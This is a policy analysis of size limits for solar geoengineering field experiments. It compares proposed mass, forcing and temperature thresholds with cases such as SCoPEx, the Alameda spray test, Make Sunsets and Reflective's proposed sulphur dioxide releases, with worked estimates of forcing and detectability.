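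Other teams released particles with little opposition. In 2011, the E-PEACE project studied how particles affect clouds off the Californian coast and described its work as atmospheric science. Campaigners did not oppose it, though SRM researchers later complained that it had escaped scrutiny by not mentioning its connection to geoengineering. The Australian team spraying sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef completed its first tests in 2020 before campaigners responded. Most projects that spread minerals also drew little criticism, even though some covered working farms.

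Low and colleagues call this kind of framing "camouflage", but caution that it is hard to tell evasion from an honest description. The Australian team also had government support and the consent of the area's Indigenous custodians, and it offered a local benefit that a balloon over Kiruna did not. Still, the contrast between SPICE and the farm trials makes it unlikely that physical size explains which experiments people oppose.

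Low and colleagues recommend consulting local people from the start, but their own cases suggest that this is not enough. A panel reviewed SPICE's social as well as technical preparations, but this did not satisfy the campaigners. The village-funded ocean fertilisation project off Canada won a local vote and permits from the village council, but scientists and campaigners elsewhere condemned it.

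### Whether an agreed limit would have helped

An agreed limit would have helped most in answering the claim that small experiments break international rules. Campaigners against SCoPEx relied on the 2010 biodiversity decision, which exempts small-scale research but sets no numerical limit, so each side could decide what "small-scale" meant. If Sweden had accepted a limit of 1,000 kg, nobody could plausibly have argued that an equipment test that released no material exceeded it.

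LOHAFEX, an Indian-German ocean fertilisation project, offers some evidence that an official ruling can allow a disputed experiment to go ahead. German ministries paused the project and asked for independent opinions on its legality and environmental effects. Low and colleagues report that these opinions favoured the experiment, and that the scientists had their data within weeks. LOHAFEX released at least 3,000 times as much material as the largest planned SCoPEx test, but the German government had asked for a judgement and was willing to follow it.

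A limit would have helped SCoPEx less than this comparison suggests. It could have given Swedish officials a reason to resist the charge of lawbreaking, but the Saami Council would still have objected to the lack of consultation and to the purpose of the research.

A size limit would probably have made no difference in Alameda. The council had expert advice that the spray was safe, but it rejected the experiment because of how the team had behaved. The National Academies had published their limits three years earlier, but the city had no duty to follow them. A national law could force a city to accept any test below a certain size, though it would also confirm residents' suspicion that scientists wanted to avoid asking them.

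Some of the duties attached to the proposed limits might have been more useful than the limits themselves. Under Parson and Keith's scheme, the Alameda team would have had to announce its plans in a public registry, and the city council could then have raised its concerns before the sprayer arrived. However, a registry only informs people, and many who objected to SCoPEx and the Alameda test wanted a say in the decision.

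### Commercial releases below the limit

Make Sunsets would pass a test based only on size. Even if a regulator counted a year's launches as one experiment, it could launch about 1,100 balloons at 0.9 kg each before reaching 1,000 kg. It could launch more than 11,000 before reaching the National Academies' worldwide limit of 10 tonnes, and Parson and Keith's exemption limit is at least as permissive.

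Many researchers would consider this a bad result. Poulin reports that they largely oppose the company because they think it discredits more responsible work. Keith, whose proposal would exempt small tests, told DW he is "much more skeptical about the role of private money" where "the whole issue is trust".

The main proposals could still exclude Make Sunsets through their conditions on scientific merit. Governments that adopted the size limits without these conditions would give the company an official basis for arguing that its balloons are acceptable. Under an aggregate limit, the company's customers could also use up part of the allowance meant for scientists.

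A ban on selling cooling credits would be simpler to enforce than a general rule about purpose, because regulators can detect a sale more easily than an intention. SRM360 notes that policymakers have already been advised to prohibit such sales and that no standards exist for verifying the credits. Some US states have gone further, passing bans that could stop the balloons altogether.

A ban on credits would not affect Stardust, which wants government contracts instead. No limit on mass or forcing would prevent its reported test inside an aircraft, since no particles would leave the plane. If the company later wanted to release a few kilograms outdoors, it could stay as far below 1,000 kg as SCoPEx did. Yedvab says governments should decide on any demonstrations or deployment, but for now this is the company's own promise. A government that wanted to hold Stardust to it would need rules on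 funding, ownership and disclosure as well as a size limit.

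## Setting a limit before the effects are known

A regulator who enforces a forcing or temperature limit needs a forecast of each experiment's effects, but many experiments exist because nobody can yet forecast those effects well. O'Loughlin and Visioni say that their hypothetical release of 1,000 kg of sulphur dioxide would help determine how much sulphate it takes to cool the planet by 1°C. The regulator would need to know that amount beforehand to check the release against a temperature limit.

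Setting a size limit before the effects are known is an example of what the National Academies call the technology control dilemma. Society can steer a technology most easily while it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects.

Errors in forecasting an experiment's effects matter most when the experiment is close to the limit. SCoPEx would have been nearly 7,000 times below Parson and Keith's exemption limit, so its forecast could have been wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the experiment would still have been under the limit. If a test were forecast to reach half the limit, an error of a factor of three could make it illegal.

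### From mass to temperature

A forecast for SAI starts with the mass of sulphur dioxide, then estimates the size of the droplets it will form, the sunlight they will reflect and the resulting drop in temperature. Droplet size is the hardest of these to estimate. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating SAI between states, notes that the droplets' size and lifetime depend on local conditions and on the particles already in the air. The Royal Society reports that the weather can change the amount of material that stays up by more than a factor of two when the injection is near the base of the stratosphere.

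These uncertainties help explain why model estimates of the forcing from a given mass of sulphur dioxide differ by a factor of two and a half. For comparison, scientists know the forcing from carbon dioxide to within 12 per cent. Converting forcing to temperature then adds the uncertainty in climate sensitivity.

MCB forecasts are much less reliable. The mass of salt needed depends heavily on grain size. The Royal Society says a spray with the natural mix of sizes would need about ten times the mass of an optimised one. The clouds' response is also uncertain. When modellers raised the number of droplets in all low ocean clouds by 50 per cent, the forcing ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 W/m² across models.

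Real clouds may respond less than models and satellite images suggest. The National Research Council cites work showing that drizzle, overlapping cloud layers, poor mixing and local clearing can weaken the effect by a factor of 2 to 10. If enough of the cloud clears, more sunlight reaches the sea than before and the test causes warming.

| | SAI | MCB |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to forcing: highest model result ÷ lowest | 2.5 | More than 17 |
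| Forcing to temperature: highest ÷ lowest | Nearly 3 | Nearly 3 |
| Mass to temperature, combining the extremes | About 7 | About 50 |
| Direction of the effect | Cooling | Usually cooling, but possibly none, or warming |

Combining the extremes overstates the likely error, because direct model estimates of the sulphur dioxide needed for 1°C of cooling differ by only a factor of two.

### Capping the mass

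An inspector can check a mass limit without forecasting the experiment's effects, but whoever chose the limit had to forecast them. They can allow for error by setting the limit well below the mass they expect to be harmful. At 1,000 kg of sulphur dioxide, even a sevenfold error in the forecast would do little harm.

This is less reassuring for new materials, because no volcano has released engineered particles and there is no natural record of what a tonne of them does. *From Particles to Policy* argues that manufactured solid particles are still easier to control than sulphur dioxide. The manufacturer sets their size in advance, which removes the most uncertain part of the forecast.

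That advantage lasts only while the particles stay separate. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), a study that set out a research programme for SAI, calculated that at the concentration needed to raise the Earth's reflectivity by 3 per cent, particles would clump in about two months if they stuck together every time they collided. Volcanic particles evidently stick much less often, but a new material might not, and particles in a fresh plume are far more crowded. Finding out how they behave would probably require the kind of small release that the limit is meant to regulate.

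### Learning from volcanoes and ships

Modellers can check their forecasts against volcanic eruptions. Many models reproduce the effects of Mount Pinatubo's eruption, but the National Academies note that they assume different amounts of sulphur dioxide, from 10 to 17 million tonnes, and release heights that differ by a few kilometres. Some may match the observed effects because their errors cancel out.

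Eruptions are also far larger than the proposed tests. The Royal Society describes several smaller, well-observed eruptions, including Raikoke in 2019, that each put around 1.5 million tonnes into the lowest part of the stratosphere, about 1.5 million times the National Academies' limit for one experiment. Scientists can therefore learn from an eruption roughly what a deployment would do, but little about a narrow plume from a balloon.

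Ship tracks are much closer in size to a marine cloud brightening (MCB) experiment. Ship exhaust contains sulphur dioxide rather than salt, but the Royal Society reports that a particle's size usually matters more than its composition. Forecasts based on visible tracks will tend to be too high because they leave out ships that produce no track. For a regulator enforcing a ceiling, overestimating the effect is safer than underestimating it.

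The 2014–15 Holuhraun eruption in Iceland is more worrying. Its sulphur made cloud droplets smaller, as models predict, but satellite data suggest it also greatly increased cloud cover, an effect that climate models generally fail to reproduce. The models may therefore underestimate how strongly some clouds respond, so a regulator who relied on them could approve a test that exceeded the limit.

### An upper bound for one tonne of sulphur dioxide

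To enforce a ceiling, a regulator doesn't need to know the most likely effect, only a value that the effect cannot exceed. Basic physics can supply one for the sunlight that sulphate reflects. For 1,000 kg of sulphur dioxide, the calculation could go as follows:

1. All the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which weighs 1,530 kg. The droplets also contain water, about a quarter of their weight, so together they weigh about 2,040 kg.
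2. Every droplet has a radius of 0.1 micrometres, which the 2009 study gives as the most efficient size for scattering sunlight. At its density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, the droplets have a total volume of 1.13 m³. Their combined cross-section is 3 × volume ÷ (4 × radius), or about 8.5 km².
3. The droplets scatter all the light that hits them and send half of it back to space. Real droplets of this size scatter less light and send more than half of it on towards the Earth.
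4. All the droplets stay up for a year. They are in daylight half the time, when they receive 1,365 W/m².

maximum annual global average forcing = 8.5 × 10⁶ m² × 1,365 W/m² × ½ × ½ ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ W/m²

This is roughly 60 to 140 times the forcing that climate models imply for a tonne. At the highest climate sensitivity, 1.4°C per W/m², it would cool the planet by 8 microkelvin for one year, or 80 nanokelvin averaged over a century. The National Academies' temperature limit is 100 nanokelvin, so a tonne would comply even under these assumptions, but not if all the droplets stayed up for two years. The calculation gives some support to the committee's 1,000 kg limit.

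The bound is nearly six times Parson and Keith's exemption limit of 10⁻⁶ W/m², so only releases below about 175 kg would be sure to qualify, whereas the model results would allow releases of 10 to 25 tonnes. For now, the lower threshold would restrict researchers very little, because 175 kg is more than 400 times the 400 g balloon release.

The bound covers only the light that the droplets themselves reflect. O'Loughlin and Visioni mention that sulphate sinking out of the stratosphere might also alter the clouds below, and ozone chemistry needs a separate assessment.

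For MCB, the mass of salt is not a useful bound, because each grain can affect a much larger mass of cloud water. Area and duration work better, since a cloud cannot reflect more sunlight than reaches it. The National Academies' ship-track example covers 2,500 km² for six hours. Even if the sun stayed directly overhead and the whole patch changed from perfectly black to perfectly reflective, the annual global average forcing would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ W/m². This figure is also the upper limit on warming if the cloud disappears. The area is the weak point, because the regulator has to assume how far the salt will drift and whether clouds outside the patch will change.

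This kind of check can also reveal problems in published estimates. The National Research Council's table of cloud brightening requirements lists 100 ships and a footprint of 100 km by 100 km for a forcing of 0.01 W/m². If the forcing is a global average, the footprint is too small, because all the sunlight reaching an area that size comes to less than 0.01 W/m² when spread over the Earth. The footprint may be for a single ship.

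### Revising the limit as results arrive

The National Academies committee expects good arguments for both lowering and raising its limits when they come up for review. Small experiments could inform the review by showing how droplets form in a plume or how quickly a new material reacts with ozone.

Small experiments would help much less with other parts of the forecast. O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that such experiments cannot resolve most uncertainties about the large-scale climate. Models also differ in how stratospheric winds carry particles around the world, and a plume study cannot resolve those differences.

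In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (Science, 2010), Alan Robock, Martin Bunzl and their co-authors argued that a small test can show how the first droplets form, but not how droplets grow in a long-running programme, when fresh gas enters air that already contains them. To observe that growth, scientists would have to create a lasting cloud of particles, which would not stay in one place. Small tests could therefore justify a better limit for other small tests but leave forecasts for large programmes almost as uncertain as before.

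### Detectability as the place to draw the line

Both main proposals base their limits on detectability. Parson and Keith's ceiling implies a detection level of about 10⁻² W/m². The National Academies set the limit for one experiment at a hundredth of what they considered detectable, which implies a detection level of about 10 microkelvin averaged over a century.

Parson and Keith's level would be about 800 times the other if both effects lasted for a century or more, and about eight times the other if each lasted a single year.

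Both are also too small to detect in the global temperature record. NASA puts the uncertainty in its annual global average at about 0.05°C for recent decades. Natural variation is larger, about 0.1°C from one year to the next according to the 2009 study.

| Implied detection level | Temperature change | Compared with measurement uncertainty | Compared with natural variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parson and Keith, forcing held until the climate settles | 0.008°C | 1/6 | 1/12 |
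| National Academies, expressed as a one-year effect | 0.001°C | 1/50 | 1/100 |
| National Academies, averaged over 100 years | 0.00001°C | 1/5,000 | 1/10,000 |

A longer record helps, but only slowly. The 2009 study used this formula for a constant global forcing:

signal-to-noise ratio = forcing × √(number of years) ÷ (2 W/m² per °C × 0.1°C)

It required a ratio of 3 for a conclusive result. At Parson and Keith's ceiling, reaching that ratio would take 3,600 years.

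The National Academies' temperature limit is therefore much stricter than their reasoning requires. If they had taken 0.1°C in one year as the smallest detectable change, a limit of a hundredth of that, 0.001°C, would have allowed a single experiment to release 8,000 to 16,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Only the separate mass limit would then have kept experiments small.

The Royal Society says the cooling from Raikoke and similar volcanic eruptions is difficult to find in the climate record, so a rule that banned only detectable cooling might allow a release of more than a million tonnes.

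The answer would be very different if the rule were based on detectable particles, because satellites can easily see the aerosol from such eruptions. Forcing is harder to detect. In one climate model, cleaner shipping fuel produced a forcing of 0.13 W/m², and the Royal Society reports that a change of that size would take about 30 years to detect. A rule based on detectability has to specify what scientists would measure, with which instruments and for how long.

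A limit based on the smallest detectable forcing would also change with the instruments. The Royal Society warns of coming gaps in satellite measurements of the stratosphere and says that missions measuring the Earth's energy balance may not continue into the 2030s. If a satellite failed, the smallest detectable forcing would rise, and the limit would allow larger experiments even though experiments had become no safer.

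### Why undetectable effects are not always harmless

There is a reasonable argument for treating undetectable effects as safe. Farms and ecosystems already cope with natural year-to-year changes in global temperature, so they should also cope with a test that changes it by much less. In a 1992 review, the US National Academy of Sciences similarly suggested keeping interventions within the climate's natural variability.

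The 2009 study objected that this considers only the size of a change, not how long it lasts. That is a good objection to a long programme but a weak one to a test lasting a day.

Local effects are a bigger problem. The ship-track example would not be detectable in the global average, yet it would change the energy balance beneath it by about 51 W/m² for six hours. Natural variation is also greater locally, so a harmful regional change can be harder to detect than a trivial global one. The 2009 study puts the natural variation in average summer temperatures in mid-latitude regions at about 3°C, 30 times the global figure.

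The Royal Society presents four simulations of Beijing with the same greenhouse gas emissions and the same stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), but different natural variation. In the ten years after SAI begins, the city warms in some simulations but not in others. If natural variation similarly obscured the effects of a large experiment, neither the scientists nor residents who blamed it for a bad decade could prove whether it was responsible.

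An experiment's effect on temperature also can't be used to estimate its effect on ozone. O'Loughlin and Visioni consider ozone's reactions with new materials, such as calcium carbonate, very uncertain and potentially serious. A particle's mass does not directly limit how much ozone it can destroy, because the reactions can continue for as long as the particle stays up. This makes it harder to find an upper bound for ozone loss than for forcing, which supports Morgan and Ricke's decision to give ozone its own axis.

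Detectability is more useful for separating process experiments from climate-response experiments than for judging harm.

### How large a climate-response test would have to be

A size limit below the level at which a climate response can be detected excludes any experiment meant to measure that response, whether or not it would be safe or useful. No permitted experiment could then check the last part of the forecast, from forcing to temperature.

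The 2009 study estimated that 0.5 W/m² over the whole planet for one year could produce a detectable cooling of 0.25°C. Its own formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 after one year and 3 after about a year and a half. The table applies the formula to other strengths and uses the Royal Society's model results for the amount of sulphur dioxide.

| Constant forcing | Minimum duration | Sulphur dioxide per year |
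|---|---|---|
| 1 W/m² | Less than 1 year | 10 to 25 million tonnes |
| 0.5 W/m² | 1.4 years | 5 to 12.5 million tonnes |
| 0.1 W/m² | 36 years | 1 to 2.5 million tonnes |
| 0.01 W/m² (Parson and Keith's ceiling) | 3,600 years | 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes |

Real tests would take longer than the formula predicts, because it ignores the slow response of the oceans and the continuing rise in greenhouse gases. The effect of a regional test would be harder to detect, because winds and currents carry heat in and out of the region, which weakens the signal, and natural variation is greater in one region than across the globe. The study found that the tropics would be the best place for a regional test, but that a global test would still give an answer sooner.

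Varying the forcing could reduce the amount of material needed. If operators strengthened and weakened it on a six-year cycle, scientists could look for a temperature change on the same cycle. According to calculations in the 2009 study, this could reveal an effect of 0.1°C in 25 years, with about 200,000 tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere. The forcing would still be 15 to 20 times Parson and Keith's ceiling.

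Robock and his co-authors concluded that testing the climate's response would need a large forcing for a decade, which would amount to full-scale deployment. Geoengineering Monitor's *why geoengineering is untested and untestable* quotes Bunzl on SRM: "You can't build a scale model of the atmosphere". He contrasts this with medicine, where researchers can try a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk.

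*Can We Test Geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) gives a more optimistic estimate. The researchers used a climate model to compare strong, short global tests with weaker, longer ones. They found that a test smaller than full deployment could reveal something meaningful about the climate's response within a decade, but that accurate estimates could take several decades or more, especially for regional rainfall. They therefore disagree with Robock's group mainly about whether a rough answer from a partial deployment is worth having. Neither result suggests that a test below the proposed ceilings could measure the climate's response.

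MacMynowski and colleagues also found that a short test could give misleading results. Rainfall over land responds as strongly to a brief forcing as to a slowly changing one, while temperature takes time to adjust. A short test would therefore probably exaggerate how much a long deployment would reduce rainfall for each degree of cooling. A government that raised the limit to allow a two-year test might learn about temperature but misjudge the risk of drought.

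More recent work still suggests that detection takes about a decade, even with full-scale deployment. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, used simulations of five ways to inject sulphur dioxide, each designed to reduce warming from about 1.5°C to 1.0°C over ten years. They trained a statistical program to identify the method from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The program became reliable 8 to 14 years after deployment began, and its accuracy peaked at 87 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They cite earlier work with the same climate model in which detecting a single method took about a decade.

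The real wait could be longer, because Petchetti and Visioni trained and tested their program on the same climate model. Scientists watching a real deployment would have only one climate to observe and would have to rely on a model that might be wrong about it.

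## Experiments between small and large

Experiments could fall in size between a plume study that uses a kilogram of sulphur and a climate-response test that uses a million tonnes a year. Parson and Keith left most of this range without a rule in 2013 because they expected few useful experiments in it. Researchers have since described several, and some researchers argue that these experiments would answer questions that smaller tests cannot.

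### The 2014 portfolio

Evidence against Parson and Keith's expectation came within a year, from the Harvard workshop that Keith helped organise in March 2014. Participants proposed experiments as if only the ordinary rules for atmospheric science applied. The table lists six of the tests that Keith and colleagues described. The last column uses the highest local forcing given for each.

| Test | Material | Area | Local forcing | Duration | Annual global average forcing |
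|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx | 1 kg of sulphur | 10 km² | 0.01 to 0.1 W/m² | 4 runs of 1 week | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ W/m² |
| Cirrus seeding | 30 g of bismuth tri-iodide | 100 km² | 1 to 10 W/m² | 4 runs of 1 week | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ W/m² |
| MCB from the coast | Sea salt | 100 km² | 0.1 to 5 W/m² | 4 runs of 2 weeks | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ W/m² |
| MCB from one ship | Sea salt | 100 km² | 5 to 50 W/m² | 4 runs of 4 weeks | 3 × 10⁻⁶ W/m² |
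| MSGX, a regional SAI test | 500 tonnes of sulphur | 1,000,000 km² | 0.2 W/m² | 6 months | 2 × 10⁻⁴ W/m² |
| MOCX, a regional MCB test | Sea salt from several ships | 40,000 km² | 50 to 100 W/m² | 4 runs of 4 weeks | 2.4 × 10⁻³ W/m² |

MSGX and MOCX fall well inside the gap between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² W/m². The single-ship test falls inside it only if the clouds respond strongly. (The energies that Keith and colleagues published for MSGX and MOCX are four times and twice what their own inputs imply, but the larger figures are also inside the gap.)

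Keith and colleagues call MSGX and MOCX scaling tests, which would check whether models that work for one plume or cloud still work across hundreds of kilometres. In MSGX, about five aircraft would spread sulphur over an area 1,000 km on each side. Scientists would measure how the sulphur mixed and how heat absorbed by the particles altered the surrounding air, and check whether satellites and aircraft gave the same readings. MOCX would brighten clouds over an area about the size of Switzerland, partly to learn whether clouds outside the area changed in ways that cancelled the effect.

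These designs may not be worth carrying out. The workshop collected scientists' ideas without first ranking what research was needed. Keith and colleagues acknowledged that most proposals had no way to measure the experiment's effect on forcing, and that some did not explain why researchers could not use a laboratory or natural clouds instead.

The portfolio also shows that calling a test "small" doesn't establish that it falls within a proposed size limit. Keith and colleagues added MOCX after the workshop, drawing on the paper *Marine cloud brightening*, which described the climate effects of its proposed tests as *de minimis*, or too small to matter. At the top of its range, MOCX would be about 2,400 times the limit for Parson and Keith's exemption.

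Mass can also be a poor guide to an experiment's forcing. The cirrus test uses 30 g of material, yet its forcing could be 1,000 times that of SCoPEx. If the effect grew in proportion to mass, about 2.5 kg of bismuth tri-iodide would reach the National Academies' temperature limit for one experiment. The mass limit of 1,000 kg would therefore barely restrain cirrus experiments, although it is the stricter of the two limits for sulphur dioxide and sea salt.

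### Three phases instead of two sizes

Redmond Roche and colleagues used an expert workshop to identify 14 experiments that would be useful and plausible. Six involve SAI, five involve MCB and three involve thinning cirrus clouds or mixed-phase clouds, which contain both ice and liquid water. They classify the experiments into three phases based on technology and law as well as size.

Two plans from the non-profit Reflective show how much the later phases can differ in size. One would release 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide from an aircraft. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* describes a possible successor that would release 25,000 tonnes over one season. The table matches these plans and SCoPEx to the phase definitions.

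| Phase | Definition | Example that fits | Proposed limits the example would cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Feasible with existing technology and rules | SCoPEx, up to 1 kg of sulphur | None of the limits on mass, forcing or temperature |
| Intermediate | Technically feasible, but likely to cross regulatory thresholds | One release of 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide | National Academies' mass limit, by a factor of 10 |
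| Distant | Plausible, but needs comprehensive review and new governance | 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in a season | The same mass limit, by a factor of 25,000, and Parson and Keith's exemption limit, by a factor of at least 1,000 |

Redmond Roche and colleagues conclude that many plausible experiments are in a "gray zone" where scientific value is high but governance is underdeveloped. This is weaker evidence of value than it sounds, because the workshop participants chose the experiments for their usefulness. It does show that 15 researchers, including several who work on clouds rather than the stratosphere, can name mid-sized tests they would want to run.

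An experiment can also move to a different phase without changing physically. If a government relaxed a permit requirement, an intermediate test could become a near one. The phases are therefore useful for finding gaps in the law, but a regulator can't use them to decide how large a test should be.

### One planeload of sulphur dioxide

In *Field Experiments* (2025), Wake Smith, the Yale lecturer who defended the Alameda experiment, outlines a test that is a hard case for the proposed limits. A business jet converted into a tanker would release sulphur dioxide or hydrogen sulphide 13 to 16 km up, at a latitude of about 50 degrees. Balloons, aircraft and satellites would track the plume around the globe for weeks. The main aim would be to learn what size the particles eventually reach, which determines how well they reflect sunlight.

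Smith says the payload would be too small to have physical effects anywhere, but doesn't give its weight. Reflective estimates that wide-body aircraft could carry 250 tonnes in two or three flights and that business jets would need roughly ten times as many. That is 8 to 13 tonnes per business jet flight, close to the 10 tonnes that Reflective wants to release.

A 10-tonne planeload would exceed the National Academies' mass limit but stay well within their temperature limit. A footnote to Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* puts the cooling at about one microkelvin, a tenth of the temperature limit when that limit is expressed as an effect lasting one year. The release would also be at or below Parson and Keith's exemption limit, which corresponds to 10 to 25 tonnes, so their proposal could exempt a flight that the National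 Academies' mass limit would forbid.

Smith's team could meet the mass limit by carrying only one tonne of gas, but the plume would fade into the background sooner. If its volume grew with the square of time, one tonne would thin to a given concentration in about nine days, compared with four weeks for 10 tonnes. Reflective expects the first week of measurements to show how new particles form and the later weeks to show how they collide and merge. On these assumptions, a one-tonne test could show how the particles form but would leave much unknown about how they collide and merge.

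Hydrogen sulphide contains nearly twice as much sulphur per tonne as sulphur dioxide, so a team that switched to it could produce nearly twice as much sulphate under the same limit on the weight of gas.

A bigger obstacle would be the 24-hour limit that ARIA, the British funding agency, sets on effects, since Smith's test is meant to measure the plume for weeks. ARIA's exception for reversible effects would not help, because nobody can retrieve sulphate from the stratosphere. ARIA could fund the test only if it decided that a measurable plume does not count as an "effect".

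Researchers may soon have a better basis for choosing the mass. e-mc2.gr's *We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Here's how*, an opinion article co-written by Reflective's leader, mentions an ARIA-funded project to find the minimum scale at which an outdoor experiment could meaningfully reduce key uncertainties. If that scale is close to one tonne, the National Academies' limit restricts useful research very little. If it is closer to 10 tonnes, the committee would have a specific reason, in its promised review, to raise the mass limit while leaving the temperature limit alone.

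### How much a larger test could teach

Some of what Smith wants to know doesn't require a release. Reflective identifies three poorly understood steps between the aircraft and a reflective particle: how the gas mixes in the aircraft's wake, how the plume spreads, and how new particles form. Computer models of airflow can help researchers study the wake. To study spreading, Reflective is considering launching pairs of small balloons, cutting the tether between them and tracking how quickly they drift apart. But how particles form depends on the gas's concentration, which depends on both the mixing and the spreading. This is Reflective's main argument for releasing sulphur dioxide and observing the whole sequence.

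The most direct attempt to put a number on the value of such tests is Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty*. It considers efficacy, the cooling that SAI would produce for each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide injected per year. The present range is about 0.07 to 0.17°C. For the 10-tonne releases, the calculation has three steps:

1. Differences in particle size account for about 40 per cent of the variance in efficacy between climate models.
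2. A successful set of releases would remove about 60 per cent of the uncertainty in particle size.
3. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 24 per cent, or about a quarter.

For the 25,000-tonne test, Reflective compared model runs that simulate sulphate with runs of the same models that dim the sun instead. The dimming runs show how much disagreement would remain if scientists knew exactly where the particles went and how large they were. The range of estimated cooling shrinks from 0.06–0.12°C to 0.07–0.09°C per million tonnes, or by up to two-thirds.

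However, the two results can't be compared directly, because the quarter is a reduction in variance and the two-thirds is a reduction in the width of the range. Width varies with the square root of variance, so removing 24 per cent of the variance narrows the range by only about 13 per cent. On that basis, the larger test could be about five times as informative as the smaller ones, not two and a half times.

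The figure for the 10-tonne tests is also fragile. It assumes the tests would halve the uncertainty about the largest particles. Reflective's scientists describe this assumption as a subjective estimate, and they accept that the plume may thin out too fast for anyone to measure those particles. In that case, by the same method, the tests would remove only about 8 per cent of the variance.

The larger test would also answer the objection from Robock, Bunzl and their co-authors that a small release cannot show how droplets grow in air that already contains some. Aircraft releasing 250 tonnes a day for a season would create those conditions, and Reflective suggests sampling individual plumes as droplets build up in the surrounding air. Satellites could follow the particles for many months. Reflective expects no effect on the climate, and notes that the 2024 eruption of Ruang in Indonesia released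 about 300,000 tonnes without a measurable effect.

These estimates are strong evidence against Parson and Keith's judgement, even though they come from an organisation that wants the research to happen and rely on a handful of models that may share the same errors. A release of 25,000 tonnes would produce a forcing of roughly 1 to 2.5 × 10⁻³ W/m², in the middle of the range where Parson and Keith expected little of scientific interest. Much of what SAI experiments could teach about efficacy seems to come from experiments in that range.

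### A cloud-brightening test in six stages

Doherty and colleagues replace the single line between small and large with six scales of marine cloud brightening experiment, based on area, duration and energy perturbation. At stage gates between the scales, decision-makers use physical and social measures to judge whether to proceed.

*A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research*, a summary by SilverLining, a non-profit that promotes SRM research, sets out the stages. Suppose a team wants to learn whether salt spray can brighten the low clouds off a particular coast. In Stage I, it would track the salt for a few hundred metres from the sprayer. In Stage II, it would follow the plume for a few kilometres as it spread and rose towards the clouds. If too few grains of the right size remained in the plume, the team would have no reason to continue.

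In Stage III, the team would try to brighten a cloud for the first time, using a single plume for a few hours. Before spraying, it would have to state its scientific goal, what would count as success, which changes its instruments could detect and how it would measure any harm. Keith and colleagues suggested that teams running tests of this kind should first predict the cloud's response with a detailed simulation, and should count the experiment as a failure if the prediction is wrong. Under this criterion, even a cloud that brightened far more than predicted would be a reason to stop and fix the model.

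Stage IV would add more plumes to see how they interact. Stage V would return to one plume but maintain it for weeks or months to cover many kinds of weather. Stage VI would use several plumes across a region of about 100 km by 100 km.

The table gives estimated sizes for three of these stages, assuming that each brightens the cloud by 10 W/m². The amount of salt is based on a sprayer that emits 4 kg an hour.

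| Stage | Assumed area and duration | Annual global average forcing | Salt from each sprayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 100 km² for 6 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ W/m² | 24 kg |
| V | 100 km² for 60 days | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ W/m² | 5,800 kg |
| VI | 10,000 km² for 60 days | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ W/m² | 5,800 kg |

The team could complete Stage III under every proposed limit. In Stage V, it would exceed the National Academies' mass limit after about ten days but remain exempt under Parson and Keith's proposal. Stage VI would be about 30 times the exemption limit but only 1/300 of the ceiling, so Parson and Keith's proposal would have no rule for it.

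SilverLining says that even Stage VI would stay below the level that measurably affects regional or global temperature or weather. This is plausible for global effects but less certain for regional ones. Reducing sunlight by 10 W/m² for 60 days removes about 52 million joules per square metre, enough to cool the top 70 m of the sea by nearly 0.2°C if the water stayed in place. Currents and natural variation would probably hide a change of that size. At 50 W/m², which is within the range Keith and colleagues gave for a single ship, the cooling would be 0.9°C by the same calculation. A regulator would therefore need to limit the strength and duration of Stage VI as well as its area.

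The social measures are harder to specify than the physical ones. The Alameda experiment is at the small end of this scale and would have met physical criteria for going ahead, but the city council stopped it anyway. A programme that reviewed social issues only at the larger stages would have missed this problem.

### Judging a test by its merits

O’Loughlin and Visioni take a different approach to deciding which tests should go ahead. They start with a risk register, a chart that ranks each uncertainty about SAI by how likely scientists are to be wrong and how serious the consequences would be. They then apply four criteria:

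- *Rigour:* independent scientists have reviewed the design.
- *Safety:* the test passes an environmental assessment like those for other experiments.
- *Usefulness:* the test addresses an important uncertainty, and modellers are likely to use the results.
- *Transparency:* the team discloses its design, results and purpose, and consults the people concerned.

In the version accepted for publication in 2026, O’Loughlin and Visioni list engagement as a fifth criterion.

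Two of O'Loughlin and Visioni's hypothetical tests show how their register differs from a numerical rule. One would measure how a new material such as calcium carbonate reacts with ozone in the stratosphere. The other would drop sulphate onto marine clouds to imitate particles sinking from above. A mass limit would treat the two alike if they used the same amount of material. The register gives the ozone test priority because a mistake about ozone could be serious. It ranks the cloud test low because the effect is probably minor and small volcanic eruptions can provide similar evidence.

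A size limit alone would permit Make Sunsets' balloon launches, but O'Loughlin and Visioni say the launches fail three of the four criteria because they are neither rigorous nor useful and no community took part in the decision to launch.

Their third example, the 1,000 kg polar release, would compare three ways of releasing the gas and is at the National Academies' limit. They would support it if earlier research had shown that details of the release could determine whether SAI is feasible. But they admit that many people would see a test of this size as a trial for deployment.

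The weakness of this approach is that it sets no maximum size. O'Loughlin and Visioni defend the safety of their 1,000 kg test by comparing it with the Holuhraun eruption. Reflective compares its 25,000-tonne test with the Ruang eruption, so a sympathetic panel could use similar reasoning to approve a test 25,000 times larger. O'Loughlin and Visioni intend the criteria for small experiments, but they define "small" partly as the smallest scale that will answer the question, which could be very large for some questions.

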